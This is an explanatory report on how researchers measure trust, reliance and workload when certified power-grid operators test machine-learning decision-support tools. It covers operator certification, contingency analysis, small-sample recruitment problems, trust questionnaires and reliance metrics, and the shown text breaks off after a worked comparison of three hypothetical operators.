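# Measuring trust and workload in studies with certified power-grid operators

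## What are certified grid operators, and what do these studies measure?

A certified grid operator holds the credential required to direct a high-voltage electricity grid in real time. ("Dispatcher" is an older word for the job.) Operators work shifts in a control room, watch the flow of power across lines and transformers, and step in when the failure of one piece of equipment could overload others. Engineers keep proposing new software to help them, some of it built on machine learning. Before a utility relies on such software, researchers need to find out how people use it. They usually run a human-in-the-loop study, in which people make the decisions while a real or simulated grid responds. The researchers record how well participants perform, how hard they have to work and how much they trust the software.

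### Who sits in the control room

*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical mid-sized control room, where a lead operator, a second operator and a shift supervisor face a wall-sized diagram of the grid. Thousands of measurements arrive from field equipment every few seconds. Very little of the work is automatic. An operator sends a command to a remote switch or talks to a field crew, who may have to drive out and turn a crank by hand.

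In the United States most operators come from line or substation crews, or ran reactors and shipboard power in the navy. Anderson and colleagues say these operators tend to be sceptical of new technology and want it to be extremely consistent before they use it, but add that the industry knows this mostly from anecdote. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), written at RTE, which runs the French high-voltage grid, describes operators as highly trained engineers, so the same job title can cover people who think quite differently.

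North America divides the work among three kinds of organisation, each with its own operators. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the rules for all of them. NERC uses "transmission operator" to mean a company, not a person; the common term elsewhere is transmission system operator (TSO). NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* specifies which certificate a person needs for a real-time position at each kind of organisation.

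| Organisation | What its operators look after | Certificates that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability coordinator (18 in North America) | The security of a whole region, with authority over the other two | Reliability Operator |
| Transmission operator (180) | Lines, transformers and voltage in its own area | Reliability Operator; Transmission Operator; or the combined Balancing, Interchange and Transmission Operator |
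| Balancing authority | The match between generation and demand, and exchanges with neighbours | Reliability Operator; Balancing and Interchange Operator; or the combined certificate |

Someone without a certificate may do this work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps ultimate responsibility. Candidates must pass an examination. Bose, Podmore and Spanel note in an article on operator training that each certificate also requires 30 hours of simulation training, which can include tabletop exercises as well as computer simulators.

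Europe has no common examination. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), each transmission system operator (TSO) trains its own real-time staff and certifies them after a formal oral, written or practical assessment. Staff need a certificate to work unsupervised in the control room. The TSO decides how long the certificate lasts, up to five years, and may extend it using its own criteria. ACER (2025), the EU's agency for energy regulators, recommended an amended text that still requires certification of real-time staff. Certified operators in an American study have therefore passed a continent-wide examination, while those in a Dutch study have passed their employer's own assessment.

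### One task, from warning to remedy

Much of the research concerns contingency analysis, which calculates which limits the grid would break if one piece of equipment failed. The software starts from a model of the grid's current state, removes one line, transformer or generator, solves for the new flows and voltages, and compares them with the limits. It then restores that item and removes the next. Engineers write this as *n* − 1, and also test pairs that could plausibly fail together, such as two lines on the same tower. For the western grid of the United States, a run can cover more than 9,000 cases. NERC's standards require an assessment every 30 minutes, but most utilities do one every five, which leaves time to repair the model if a run fails.

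Anderson and colleagues give an example from Cascadia, a fictional grid used for training. Three parallel lines join Seattle and Renton. Line 3 is out of service, and lines 1 and 2 each carry about 70% of their thermal limit, the most they can carry without overheating. If either line tripped, the other would have to carry both loads, about 140% of its limit. An operator can do this sum mentally and estimate a 40% overload, which is close enough to the software's figure of 34.8% to be confirmed by it. The overload would cause protective relays to disconnect the second line too, its load would shift elsewhere, and a cascade of failures could follow.

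The operator now looks for the cause. Here it is plainly the missing line, but in other cases it could be a heatwave, a generator that has tripped or an error in the model. Remedies come roughly in order of cost:

- Switching is free. The operator might return a line to service, or connect a capacitor, a device that raises local voltage.
- Changing generation costs money, because it moves the grid away from its cheapest pattern of supply. For the Seattle–Renton problem it would mean more output on the receiving side and less on the sending side.
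- Load shedding means cutting off customers, and it is the last resort. Operators do sometimes use it ahead of the failure they fear. After a violent storm in Ohio in June 2022 had brought down a number of lines, they called for 500 megawatts of cuts to prevent a cascade.

When the predicted problem is low voltage, most US utilities' manuals forbid operators to adjust the tap on a transformer, which changes the ratio between its two voltages. The adjustment is an obvious response, but it typically makes the underlying instability worse and can end in voltage collapse.

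After choosing an action, the operator tests it against the present state of the grid and then against the other contingencies, since fixing one overload can create another. Once the reliability coordinator approves the plan, the operator carries it out. The time allowed depends on the limit. If the grid exceeds a limit whose violation could destabilise a whole region, operators have 15 minutes to bring it back within that limit. When a milder violation is predicted, they first decide whether to act at all.

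Experienced operators seldom compare every option. Anderson and colleagues apply a model that the psychologist Gary Klein developed from firefighters' decisions. In this model, an expert recognises a familiar pattern, thinks of one action, imagines how it would play out, and considers another only if the first would not work. Grid operators do the same, using software to check the numbers.

### Where a decision-support tool comes in

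Contingency analysis identifies a problem, and the operator has to find the remedy. Marot and colleagues describe operators who look for remedies mostly by hand, drawing on experience, and then check them in a simulation. A decision-support tool proposes remedies, but the operator still makes the decision and carries it out.

Two such tools matter most in what follows. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) tested ACAT, a prototype whose neural network recommends actions against a predicted violation. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) studied GridOptions, which the Dutch TSO TenneT has in its control room. GridOptions deals with congestion over the next 24 hours, a slower problem than a 15-minute emergency. It offers several strategies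 with evidence for and against each. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) credits this design with reducing both over-reliance and under-reliance, a claim that needs to be tested separately.

European law already has a similar arrangement between organisations. Under Article 78 of the 2017 regulation (EUR-Lex), a regional coordinator recommends a remedy and explains why. The transmission system operator (TSO) decides whether to follow the recommendation and must explain a refusal.

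In August 2024, Anderson and colleagues thought that few, if any, machine-learning tools for contingency analysis had reached utility control rooms, because the grid's layout keeps changing and valid training data are hard to produce. Researchers therefore often have only a prototype to test.

### Trust, reliance, workload and situation awareness

Suppose a tool answers the Seattle–Renton warning with advice to raise output at a power station near Renton.

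*Trust* is the attitude that the tool will help when the outcome is uncertain. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the tool's output or leaving a task to it. An operator can have either without the other. One who doubts the tool may follow its advice anyway, because ten of the fifteen minutes have passed and they have no better idea. A colleague who trusts the tool may reject the same advice after hearing by phone that the power station has a faulty pump. The colleague would score higher on a trust questionnaire, even though a log of actions would show more reliance by the operator who doubts the tool.

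A similar pattern appears in the record of the August 2003 blackout in North America. In *Human Factors for Situation Assessment in Power Grid Operations*, Guttromson, Greitzer and colleagues (2007) examined transcripts of the operators' telephone calls and found them asking neighbouring control rooms for information that displays could have supplied. Measured by behaviour, the operators relied little on the displays, but they may not have distrusted them. They also told each other what their control rooms had decided and were about to do, which a display of equipment status does not show.

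*Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a tool gives an operator ten pieces of advice, of which nine are sound and one wrongly recommends using a transformer tap to correct low voltage. An operator who accepts all ten relies on the tool appropriately nine times, while one who rejects all ten does so once. Researchers call accepting wrong advice misuse and rejecting sound advice disuse. If all ten pieces had been sound, the operator who accepted everything would have looked perfect, so some studies include a deliberately wrong piece of advice, called a seeded error, to see whether anyone notices. Viebahn and colleagues point out that their test of GridOptions contained no situation in which the tool gave a poorer solution.

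*Workload* is the demand a task makes on a person's limited mental capacity. *Situation awareness* has three levels: perceiving the state of the grid, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. In the example, these are seeing that line 3 is out, understanding that neither line 1 nor line 2 has the spare capacity to carry the other's load, and foreseeing the 140%. Lighter work can free attention for the grid, but it does not always improve awareness. A tool that provides a finished remedy could reduce both workload and awareness, because the operator never has to trace the cause. Presenting four options could raise both, since there is more to read and check, but the operator might still take the action he or she would have taken unaided, in which case reliance has not changed in any useful sense.

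Marot and colleagues worry about the first of these outcomes. They argue that persuasive recommendations could lead control-room staff to rely on the system and gradually lose their expertise, with potentially catastrophic results when it fails. They base this argument on experience with automation in general and offer no measurements from grid operators.

### How the usual study works

In the basic design, researchers compare how participants resolve scenarios with and without the tool. If the same people work in both conditions, each serves as their own baseline, which helps a lot when operators differ and only a handful are available. But practice and fatigue carry over from one condition to the next, so researchers have to vary the order. They also need matched scenarios, because an overload is no longer new to an operator who has already resolved it. Putting different people in each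 condition avoids the carry-over, but then differences between people get mixed up with the effect of the tool, and separating them takes many more participants.

Some studies have no comparison condition. Viebahn and colleagues had TenneT's operators work with GridOptions and rate it, but did not have them do the same job without it. Developers can learn from such ratings whether users find the tool pleasant and easy to use, but without a baseline they cannot tell whether it reduced anyone's workload.

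While the scenarios run, a chest harness can record heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to fall as mental load rises. The simulator logs every action and its time. The actions are hard to judge because several different remedies may fix the same violation, so there is no single correct answer to compare them with. Wenskovitch and colleagues used completion time and two penalty scores, which are lower for better solutions. The action penalty grows with each switching operation, each generator started or stopped, and the size of any change in output. The system penalty adds up how far each component still lies outside its limits.

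Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues (2023) report in *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* that a person working with a recommender matched or beat the score of a participant working without it on continuous control actions in 57% of scenarios. The result is modest because that figure includes ties. It also does not measure whether the person followed the recommender's advice.

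After the trial, operators complete a questionnaire about trust and the NASA-TLX, in which they rate their workload on six scales. An interview usually follows. Wenskovitch and colleagues plan to use heart data to measure cognitive load, logs to measure performance, the survey to measure trust and the interview to gain insight. Their plan has no separate measure of reliance. The logs could provide one if they record the tool's advice alongside the operator's actions, and if somebody has worked out which advice the operator should have followed.

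A utility considering one of these tools wants to know how its own operators will use it on an ordinary night shift, months after the novelty has gone. The study shows only how a few people, sometimes students and sometimes a single expert, used it in a short trial with scenarios that researchers wrote. Bose and colleagues estimate that new tools take months to become comfortable, so even the same operators might behave differently later. Other operators might behave differently from the start, and no one loses power in a simulated overload. If participants were asked about trust but their reliance wasn't recorded, the utility also has to assume that people act on what they say they believe.

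## Who takes part in the studies, and why so few certified operators?

Studies of control-room software often involve fewer than ten people, and it is hard to tell from the papers whether any of them are certified operators. Five studies show the range but do not cover the whole field.

Greitzer, Podmore and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental Evaluation of Electric Power Grid Visualization Tools in the EIOC*, tested two new displays with seven employees of three utilities. The tests took place in the Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center (EIOC), a mock control room at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory in Washington State. At the same laboratory, Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance for Power Grid*, tested the ACAT recommender with one research engineer.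 At Texas A&M University, Gooris, Peres and colleagues (2022), in *The Use of Eye Tracking as a Measure of Situation Awareness*, had three students respond to a simulated tornado that cut three transmission lines. Viebahn and colleagues worked with eight senior operators at TenneT. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations*, had the largest group, 15 Nordic grid operators, who answered a questionnaire but did not use a tool.

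| Study | People | Occupation | Certification stated? | Setting | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greitzer and colleagues, 2009 | 7 | Six system operators of various ranks, one generation dispatcher | Not in the description of participants | Mock control room, fictional grid | Behaviour |
| Wenskovitch and colleagues, 2022 | 1 | Research engineer | No | Mock control room, simulated grid | Trust, workload, behaviour |
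| Gooris and colleagues, 2022 | 3 | Students | No | Simulated 42-bus grid, with the experimenter on a video call | Behaviour, including eye movements |
| Viebahn and colleagues, 2025 | 8 | Senior operators | No | TenneT's own control room | Trust and behaviour (8 people), workload (3 people) |
| Svensson and colleagues, 2026 | 15 | Grid operators | Not in the abstract | Questionnaire | Attitudes to automation |

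Only the ACAT trial and the TenneT test measured trust, workload and behaviour together. At TenneT, all eight operators answered the trust questionnaire, but just three rated their workload. Across the five studies, four people, including the engineer, supplied all three measures.

### What "operator" can mean

A certified operator works under current procedures and has the authority to disconnect customers if the grid requires it. Former operators have done the same job, but their knowledge may predate the current rules and software. An engineer with control-room experience may have run a grid, or may only have installed and maintained the operators' software. Students have usually done neither, although they may know a particular simulator very well.

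Papers often call all of these people operators. The abstract of the ACAT trial refers to operator cognitive load, operator performance and operator trust. The participant was working as a research engineer and had a doctorate in power systems and previous jobs at several utilities. Wenskovitch and colleagues list "real time control room operation" among his areas of expertise, along with the deployment of control-room software. That could describe a former operator or an engineer who worked alongside operators for years but never took a shift. Elsewhere they call him a "domain expert", which is accurate but doesn't show whether he ever worked as an operator.

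The eye-tracking study is less clear about who took part. In the introduction, Gooris and colleagues explain that experienced students stood in for operators. In the methods section, they call the same three people "power system subject matter experts" who already knew the simulation. The abstract mentions neither students nor the number of participants, and describes a test "within the confines of a typical control room". Someone who read only the abstract could easily assume that the participants were working operators.

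Greitzer and colleagues describe their seven participants in much more detail. Four were system operators, one was a chief system operator, one combined a senior operator's job with coordinating training, and one dispatched generation. Most or all of them probably held a certificate, since such work usually requires one. All seven had experience with a balancing authority and five with a transmission operator, but none had worked for a reliability coordinator. The experiment therefore could not show whether one of the displays, a map of contingencies, helps reliability coordinators oversee a whole region, as the researchers expected it to.

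Viebahn and colleagues report that the "complete end-user population" took part, meaning the eight senior operators who used GridOptions at the time. A reader could take the phrase to mean everyone who works in TenneT's control room. A paper could prevent most of this confusion with one sentence in the abstract giving each participant's current certificate, years at the desk and date of last shift.

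### How many people there are to ask

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*, about 8,600 people worked as power distributors and dispatchers in 2025. This is only a rough guide to the number of certified operators. It includes people who run local distribution networks, many of whom may not need a certificate, but excludes Canadians and probably also Americans who still hold a certificate but have moved into training or management. The true number is likely in the thousands.

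Certified operators are hard to recruit because the few thousand of them are scattered among well over a hundred organisations, and each control room needs only a small staff. Filling the three posts in a typical mid-sized room around the clock takes 504 hours of work a week, or about 13 people on 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays and illness. A study that needed eight participants from such a room would have to recruit more than half of its staff.

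Operators could not all come on the same day either, because they typically work rotating shifts of 8 or 12 hours, and some are always on duty while others are asleep. A participant who arrives straight from several night shifts may also be so tired that researchers can learn little about the tool from their workload score.

### Why employers hesitate to release them

The ACAT trial took three part-day sessions, one of which included training on the simulated grid and the software. The median wage for distributors and dispatchers is $106,730 a year, or about $51 an hour, so one participant's wages would come to roughly $1,200 even if each session took a full eight-hour shift. That is a small sum for a funded research project, so wages are unlikely to be the main obstacle.

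Finding a replacement is harder, because an engineer without a certificate cannot take over the desk alone and the relief has to come from the same 13 or so people. Eight participants in a study as long as the ACAT trial would need 24 releases from work. Some sessions would fall on rest days, but the operators would then lose recovery time.

Training already takes operators away from the desk. NERC requires them to complete continuing education every three years to keep their certificates. When NERC (2019) collected comments on a plan for a single credential, one respondent put the requirement for reliability coordinators' staff at 200 hours per three-year period, or more than eight working days a year, and objected to cutting it to 140. FERC, the US energy regulator, also describes a duty to give many operators emergency training on a simulator. Training managers may therefore be reluctant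 to release operators for three more days for a study.

Utilities also have a security reason to restrict recording. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that staff at transmission stations usually work under heightened security, and researchers who film the screens of a real control room could capture details that would help an attacker. A fictional grid avoids this problem, and PNNL used one in 2009.

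Operators may have their own worries about being recorded. In the 2009 experiments, the researchers filmed participants, captured their screens and asked them to explain their thoughts aloud. Two experts then scored the results, one from Grant County Public Utility District in Washington and one from Portland General Electric in Oregon. The industry is small, so a participant might well know the person scoring the video. Employers also have a legal duty to verify that their operators can do their assigned tasks. Unless the researchers promise to keep individual results from employers, operators who doubt their own performance have a sensible reason not to take part.

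Wenskovitch and colleagues attribute the shortage of operators to COVID-19 and the critical nature of grid operations. The pandemic restrictions have ended, but control rooms still have to be staffed. For a larger follow-up, they planned to recruit "several engineers", so it might not have included any certified operators either.

### What persuades people to come

Participants in the 2009 experiments could earn continuing-education credit, which operators already needed, because NERC had accepted the session in advance as an Individual Learning Activity. The arrangement still existed in October 2025, when Hoke and Curley (2025) briefed trainers at PJM, a large regional grid operator in the eastern United States, on how providers apply for approval and award hours.

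The credit matters because operators need training hours to keep their certificates. According to *How to get NERC Certified*, a guide from the training company HSI, an operator who misses the required hours has the certificate suspended for a year and may not perform certified duties in that time. If the hours are still missing at the end of the year, the certificate expires. A study that carries credit can replace training the operator needed anyway, which makes it easier for both the operator and the employer to agree to take part.

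Offering NERC hours to participants has limits, though. According to HSI, NERC counts hours from a given course once a year, or up to twice if the course deals with emergencies. Researchers who wanted to study the same operators every month, to see how their reliance on a tool changed as they got used to it, would soon run out of credit to offer. NERC hours would also mean little to TenneT's operators, because their employer sets its own conditions for renewing a certificate.

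Researchers could also run studies at training events that operators already attend. Bose and colleagues describe PJM's annual training, where a total of 120 users work on 30 simulations of the fictional Cascadia grid in one classroom. That is more than three times the 34 people in all five studies combined. The organisers reuse their training plans and know how well trainees usually do, so a researcher who added a decision-support tool to some of the exercises would have a useful baseline. The main difficulty is that an average of four people share each simulation. If a team accepts bad advice, researchers may not be able to tell from the log who trusted it and who was overruled, and they can't treat the behaviour of four people who confer as four independent observations.

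Questionnaires could reach even more operators. NERC surveys certified operators across the industry to decide what its examinations should cover, and researchers could send out a few questions about trust the same way. The answers would show operators' attitudes much better than 15 replies can, though they would not record behaviour.

### Who agrees to take part

Recruiting more operators does not correct a study's trust ratings if those who like new software are more likely to volunteer. Suppose half of a utility's operators like new software and would give a tool 4 out of 5 for trust, while the other half are wary and would give it 2. The true average is 3. If 60% of the first group volunteer but only 20% of the second, the sample will have three enthusiasts for every sceptic and an average rating of 3.5. Doubling the number of volunteers at the same rates leaves the average at 3.5 and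 makes it look more certain.

In general, the error equals the covariance between people's willingness to volunteer and their trust, divided by their average willingness. Here that is 0.2 divided by 0.4, which gives the half-point error. When few people volunteer, even a weak link between volunteering and trust can distort the result. If everyone takes part, willingness no longer varies and the error disappears.

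The bias could also run the other way, because operators who are unhappy with their software may be more willing to take part. Svensson and colleagues found that past experience of outdated systems and too many tools contributed to their respondents' hesitation about automation. Such experiences might make people especially keen to fill in a questionnaire, or too fed up to bother. Nobody can tell which effect was larger without knowing who declined.

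Continuing-education credit probably reduces this kind of bias, because it gives sceptics of new software a reason to attend. It may introduce other differences, because people short of hours will be more interested than those who have finished their training for the period, and some may come for the certificate and give the tool little thought. Greitzer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not draw their participants at random and advise caution in generalising. All seven were over 40, so the experiments could not show whether younger operators take to new displays more readily or check them less carefully.

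All eight people in TenneT's user group took part, which avoided the problem of volunteers within that group. But they were all senior operators, and less experienced colleagues might trust the tool more or less than they did. For the workload ratings, the researchers used only three of the eight. They chose two for their excellent results in an earlier exercise with the tool, and a third, who had done less well, to check whether familiarity made a difference. This was a reasonable way to study how practised users work, but a poor way to estimate the whole group's workload, because people who find a tool easy to operate are also likely to find it less demanding.

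The operators also faced some social pressure. Two of the five authors worked for TenneT, and each operator took part individually in the company's own control room. It is awkward to tell a colleague that a new tool is no good. The operators' trust scores were only moderate, which suggests they were not just being polite, but the scores might have been even lower if outsiders had collected them anonymously.

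A researcher could easily check for some of this self-selection. Before asking for volunteers, the utility could give every operator a short anonymous questionnaire about the tool, including a question on whether they would be willing to test it. If willing and unwilling operators gave similar trust scores, self-selection would be less of a worry. If the scores differed by a point or more, the researcher would know roughly how far to adjust the results and would have good reason to persuade a few sceptics to take part.

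## Do trust questionnaires show whether an operator will rely on a tool?

A trust questionnaire shows what operators think of a tool, which gives some idea of whether they will want to use it, but it cannot show whether they will reject the tool's advice when it is wrong. To learn that, researchers have to record how operators respond to a mix of good and bad advice, which the grid studies have rarely done.

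### What the questionnaires ask

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) cites a review that found 30 separate questionnaires for measuring trust in technology. The review also found that researchers most often wrote their own questions, and that many asked only one.

Madsen and Gregor's Human-Computer Trust scale (2000) suits a decision-support tool because many of its 25 statements are about advice. Experienced computer users named the things they associated with trusting a computer, and Madsen and Gregor then refined these into five constructs.

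| Construct | A typical statement, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Reliability | The system responds the same way whenever the conditions are the same |
| Technical competence | Its advice is as good as a highly competent person's |
| Understandability | I understand how it will help me with my decisions |
| Faith | I believe its advice even when I can't be certain it is correct |
| Personal attachment | I would feel a loss if I could no longer use it |

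People rate each statement on a scale from "not at all" to "very much", and researchers average the answers for each construct or for the whole questionnaire. It is hard to predict reliance from the overall average. An operator who understands a recommender well may know which situations it handles badly. That knowledge raises the understandability score, but it should make the operator reject more advice in those situations. High faith also raises the average, but it means the operator believes advice without being able to confirm it, which should worry a utility.

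*Human Computer trust*, Aalto University's short guide to the scale, says that the emotional constructs are the scale's strongest indicators of trust and that nobody had yet reported a full validation. If the guide is right about those constructs, the scale measures trust best through faith and attachment, which are the least related to whether the tool deserves trust.

The most widely used questionnaire is a checklist of 12 statements. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) objected that earlier questionnaires came from researchers' theories, so they tried to base theirs on what ordinary people mean by trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped them sort a long list of candidate words. Another 120 students rated how closely 96 words related to trust or distrust. Finally, 30 students each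 judged the similarity of all 435 possible pairs of 30 words, which included "love" and "sneaky".

A statistical method then grouped words that people had judged similar, and Jian and colleagues wrote a statement for each group. For example, "deception," "lie," "falsity" and "phony" formed one group, which became "The system is deceptive." None of the words came from control-room operators.

Seven of the 12 statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system," and the other five express distrust. People rate each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Researchers subtract each distrust rating from 8, so that a high number always means more trust, and then average all 12 ratings. For example, if an operator rates every distrust statement 2 and every trust statement 5, the distrust ratings become 6s, and the score is 65 divided by 12, or 5.4. A researcher who forgot the reversal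 would get 3.75 and underestimate the operator's trust.

### How well the scores measure trust

The expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) point out that Jian and colleagues tested single words when developing the checklist but published full statements, without explaining how they derived the statements from the words. It is unclear whether anyone tested the statements at the time.

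The reviewers also noticed that the word groups behind the statements seem to match the results for trust between people better than those for trust in machines. This may only be a captioning mistake, because the groupings that Jian and colleagues describe in their text for machines appear in the diagram captioned for people, and vice versa.

A second difficulty is that trust and distrust may not be opposite ends of one scale. Jian and colleagues treated them that way because the words students rated as close to trust were almost always rated as far from distrust (a correlation of about −0.95). Later analyses, including CSIRO's, found that answers to the 12 statements fall into two related groups, roughly trust and distrust. An operator might well be confident in a tool on an ordinary day but wary of it in a storm, and a single average would hide this. However, the CSIRO team could not rule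 out that the two groups appear only because people answer negatively worded statements differently.

The same team gave the checklist its most thorough test so far. In two studies, 540 Americans read a description of an AI system, such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan, and rated their trust in it. Some read about a system that performed well or treated its users fairly, and others about one that did not. Average trust differed between the good and bad versions by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, a very large effect. The checklist therefore detects the difference between good and bad systems, at least when the description makes it obvious. Grid operators comparing two decent recommenders would be judging a much subtler difference.

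The questionnaire may also bias answers in one direction, which Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues set out to test in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* A bias that raised every score by the same amount would have little effect on a comparison between two tools, but it would matter a great deal in a study of one tool, where the researcher has only the score to judge whether 5 out of 7 is high.

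The checklist's wording poses an extra problem in grid studies because "the system" usually means the power system in a control room. Its terms "reliable" and "security" also have technical meanings there. An operator who reads "The system is reliable" could reasonably rate the grid instead of the tool. Researchers therefore need to name the tool, as the CSIRO team did with "the AI assistant" in their short version.

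Changing more than the tool's name is riskier. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers how researchers have adapted the checklist, warns that altering its components can easily undo its validation. Leaving out awkward statements can shift the score even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose operators find it absurd to call a neural network deceptive or underhanded and rate both statements 1, which becomes 7 after reversal. If their other ten answers average 4, the full checklist gives 4.5. A study that dropped those two statements would report 4.0, half a point less trust from operators with the same opinions. It is safer to change only the name of the tool, try the wording on a few operators first and publish the exact statements.

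Twelve statements are also too many to ask after every scenario. The CSIRO team cut the list to three, covering how confident people are in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. In two further studies with 362 people, the short version performed much like the full one. It has no statement about honesty or integrity, which probably matters little for a contingency-analysis tool. But the three statements mean nearly the same thing, so the answers cannot show why an operator trusts the tool.

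### Attitudes without behaviour: 15 Nordic operators

*Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes in detail an attitude questionnaire with 15 respondents. The 2026 article by Svensson and colleagues appears to use the same replies. Svensson sent the questions through a contact at each Nordic transmission system operator (TSO). Some contacts never answered, and the companies keep the number of their operators confidential, so nobody can calculate a response rate.

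The respondents balanced supply and demand, switched equipment, analysed security limits or oversaw the whole shift. They answered 20 questions, some in their own words and some on a five-point scale of agreement.

| Statement | Agreed | Neither | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support tools with more automation will become more common | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Such tools will make my tasks more efficient | 12 | 3 | 0 |
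| I am optimistic about their introduction | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| My present tools improve my job performance | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| I am satisfied with my present tools | 4 | 2 | 9 |

These operators expected much more from future tools than they got from their current ones. Their written answers help explain why. They complained of too many tools, outdated systems, and new tools that arrived full of bugs and without a proper introduction. One feared that staff would forget how to do the work without automation. When a utility introduces a recommender, its operators may be sceptical because of their experience with earlier tools, and better training on the new one may not overcome that.

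The answers do not show how much the operators rely on their tools. Nine were dissatisfied with their tools but presumably used them on every shift, since a control room offers few alternatives. One engineer described the frustration when complicated systems give wrong answers or stop working "when we rely on them". A power system analyst wrote that staff double-check everything, and wished they could calculate once and trust the result. This answer comes closest to reporting behaviour, but the staff may check because they distrust the numbers or because their procedures require it.

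Most of the questions were also about automation in general. An operator could welcome more automation and still refuse to follow a particular recommender because it gave bad advice about an overload the week before.

### A contest about trust with no operator

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 contest in which entrants submitted programs to run a simulated grid, with no human operators involved. The contest attracted 100 participants. Each program was tested in 24 week-long scenarios, while an "opponent" program disconnected a line about once a day. Entrants' programs had to keep the grid running cheaply and raise an alarm when they were likely to fail, so that a human could in principle take over.

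A number called the attention budget stood in for the human operator. Each alarm used one point of the budget, which recovered by 1.5 points a day and could never exceed three. A program that had used up its budget therefore had to wait 16 hours before it could raise another alarm. If the grid blacked out, an alarm counted only if it had come between 10 minutes and an hour beforehand, ideally 35 minutes. An alarm at the ideal time scored 100 points if it was for the right part of the grid and about 67 if it was for the wrong part. A program lost 200 points for a blackout without a valid alarm. Alarms made up 30% of the final score, and the cost of running the grid made up the other 70%.

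The winning program and the runner-up each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave valid warning of five of its eight failures, and the runner-up gave warning of four. Only one of these nine warnings earned the full 100 points. Marot and colleagues concluded that neither program was yet trustworthy enough.

The competition tested whether software can recognise its own limits, which an operator would want it to do. It did not measure trust, because no one was using the programs. A program that got through the week also earned the full 100 alarm points however many alarms it had raised, though the number would probably matter to an operator. The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day, or more than four in a full week, and in most weeks no blackout followed. An operator might welcome those warnings, or might start to ignore them within a couple of months.

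In a further experiment, Marot and colleagues attached a simple alarm rule to two controllers. For a controller that took no action, the rule gave valid warning of failures in 21 of 24 scenarios. For a far more capable controller, it did so in 13, because that controller's failures were harder to foresee. So a controller that no operator would use can still get a good alarm score.

### Recording what operators do with advice

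Researchers can measure reliance in several ways, and most of them need only a good log from the simulator.

- *Acceptance rate* is the share of recommendations that the operator follows.
- *Switching* requires the operator to choose an action before seeing the advice and then decide again. The switch rate is the number of times the operator changes to the tool's answer, divided by the number of times the two disagreed at first.
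- *Checking* means running a simulation, opening the tool's evidence or phoning a colleague before acting.
- *Response time* runs from the appearance of the advice to the operator's decision.
- *Response to seeded errors* is whether the operator accepts, questions or rejects them.

Checks and response times are ambiguous measures of reliance. Operators normally test an action in software before carrying it out, whoever suggested it, so a check may only mean that they are following the manual. A quick acceptance may come from an expert who recognised the problem at once or from someone who hardly looked. Comparing the same operator across cases is more informative. An operator who takes 40 seconds over sound advice and three minutes over wrong advice has probably noticed that something was wrong, even if he finally accepts the wrong advice.

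Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. Eight measured how often people accepted the advice, and eight measured how often they switched to it from a different answer. Raees and Papangelis argue that neither measure shows whether people relied on the advice appropriately, because neither accounts for whether the advice was right. Calculating acceptance separately for right and wrong advice is a simple improvement. But an operator who follows right advice may have been about to do the same thing anyway, in which case the tool made no difference.

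In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that count only cases in which the person and the tool disagreed and one of them was right. Ten of the 22 experiments used at least one of these ratios.

- *Correct switches to right advice* (the technical name is relative AI reliance). Take all the cases in which the operator's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. The ratio is the share of those cases in which the operator switched to the right answer.
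- *Correct refusals of wrong advice* (relative self-reliance). Take all the cases in which the operator's first answer was right and the advice was wrong. The ratio is the share of those cases in which the operator kept the right answer.

### Twenty recommendations, three operators

Suppose a tool makes 20 recommendations, 16 right and 4 wrong. Anna accepts all 20. Ben accepts 14 of the right ones and none of the wrong ones. Carl also accepts 14, but these are 10 right ones and all 4 wrong ones.

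Calculating the ratios also requires the operators' first answers, which we assume were equally accurate for all three. Before seeing the advice, each had chosen the right action on 10 of the 16 problems where the advice was right and a wrong one on the other 6. Each had also chosen the right action on all 4 problems where the advice was wrong, so without the tool each would have scored 14 out of 20.

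| | Anna | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 20 of 20 (100%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Switch rate | 10 of 10 (100%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Correct switches to right advice | 6 of 6 (100%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| Correct refusals of wrong advice | 0 of 4 (0%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Right final decisions | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

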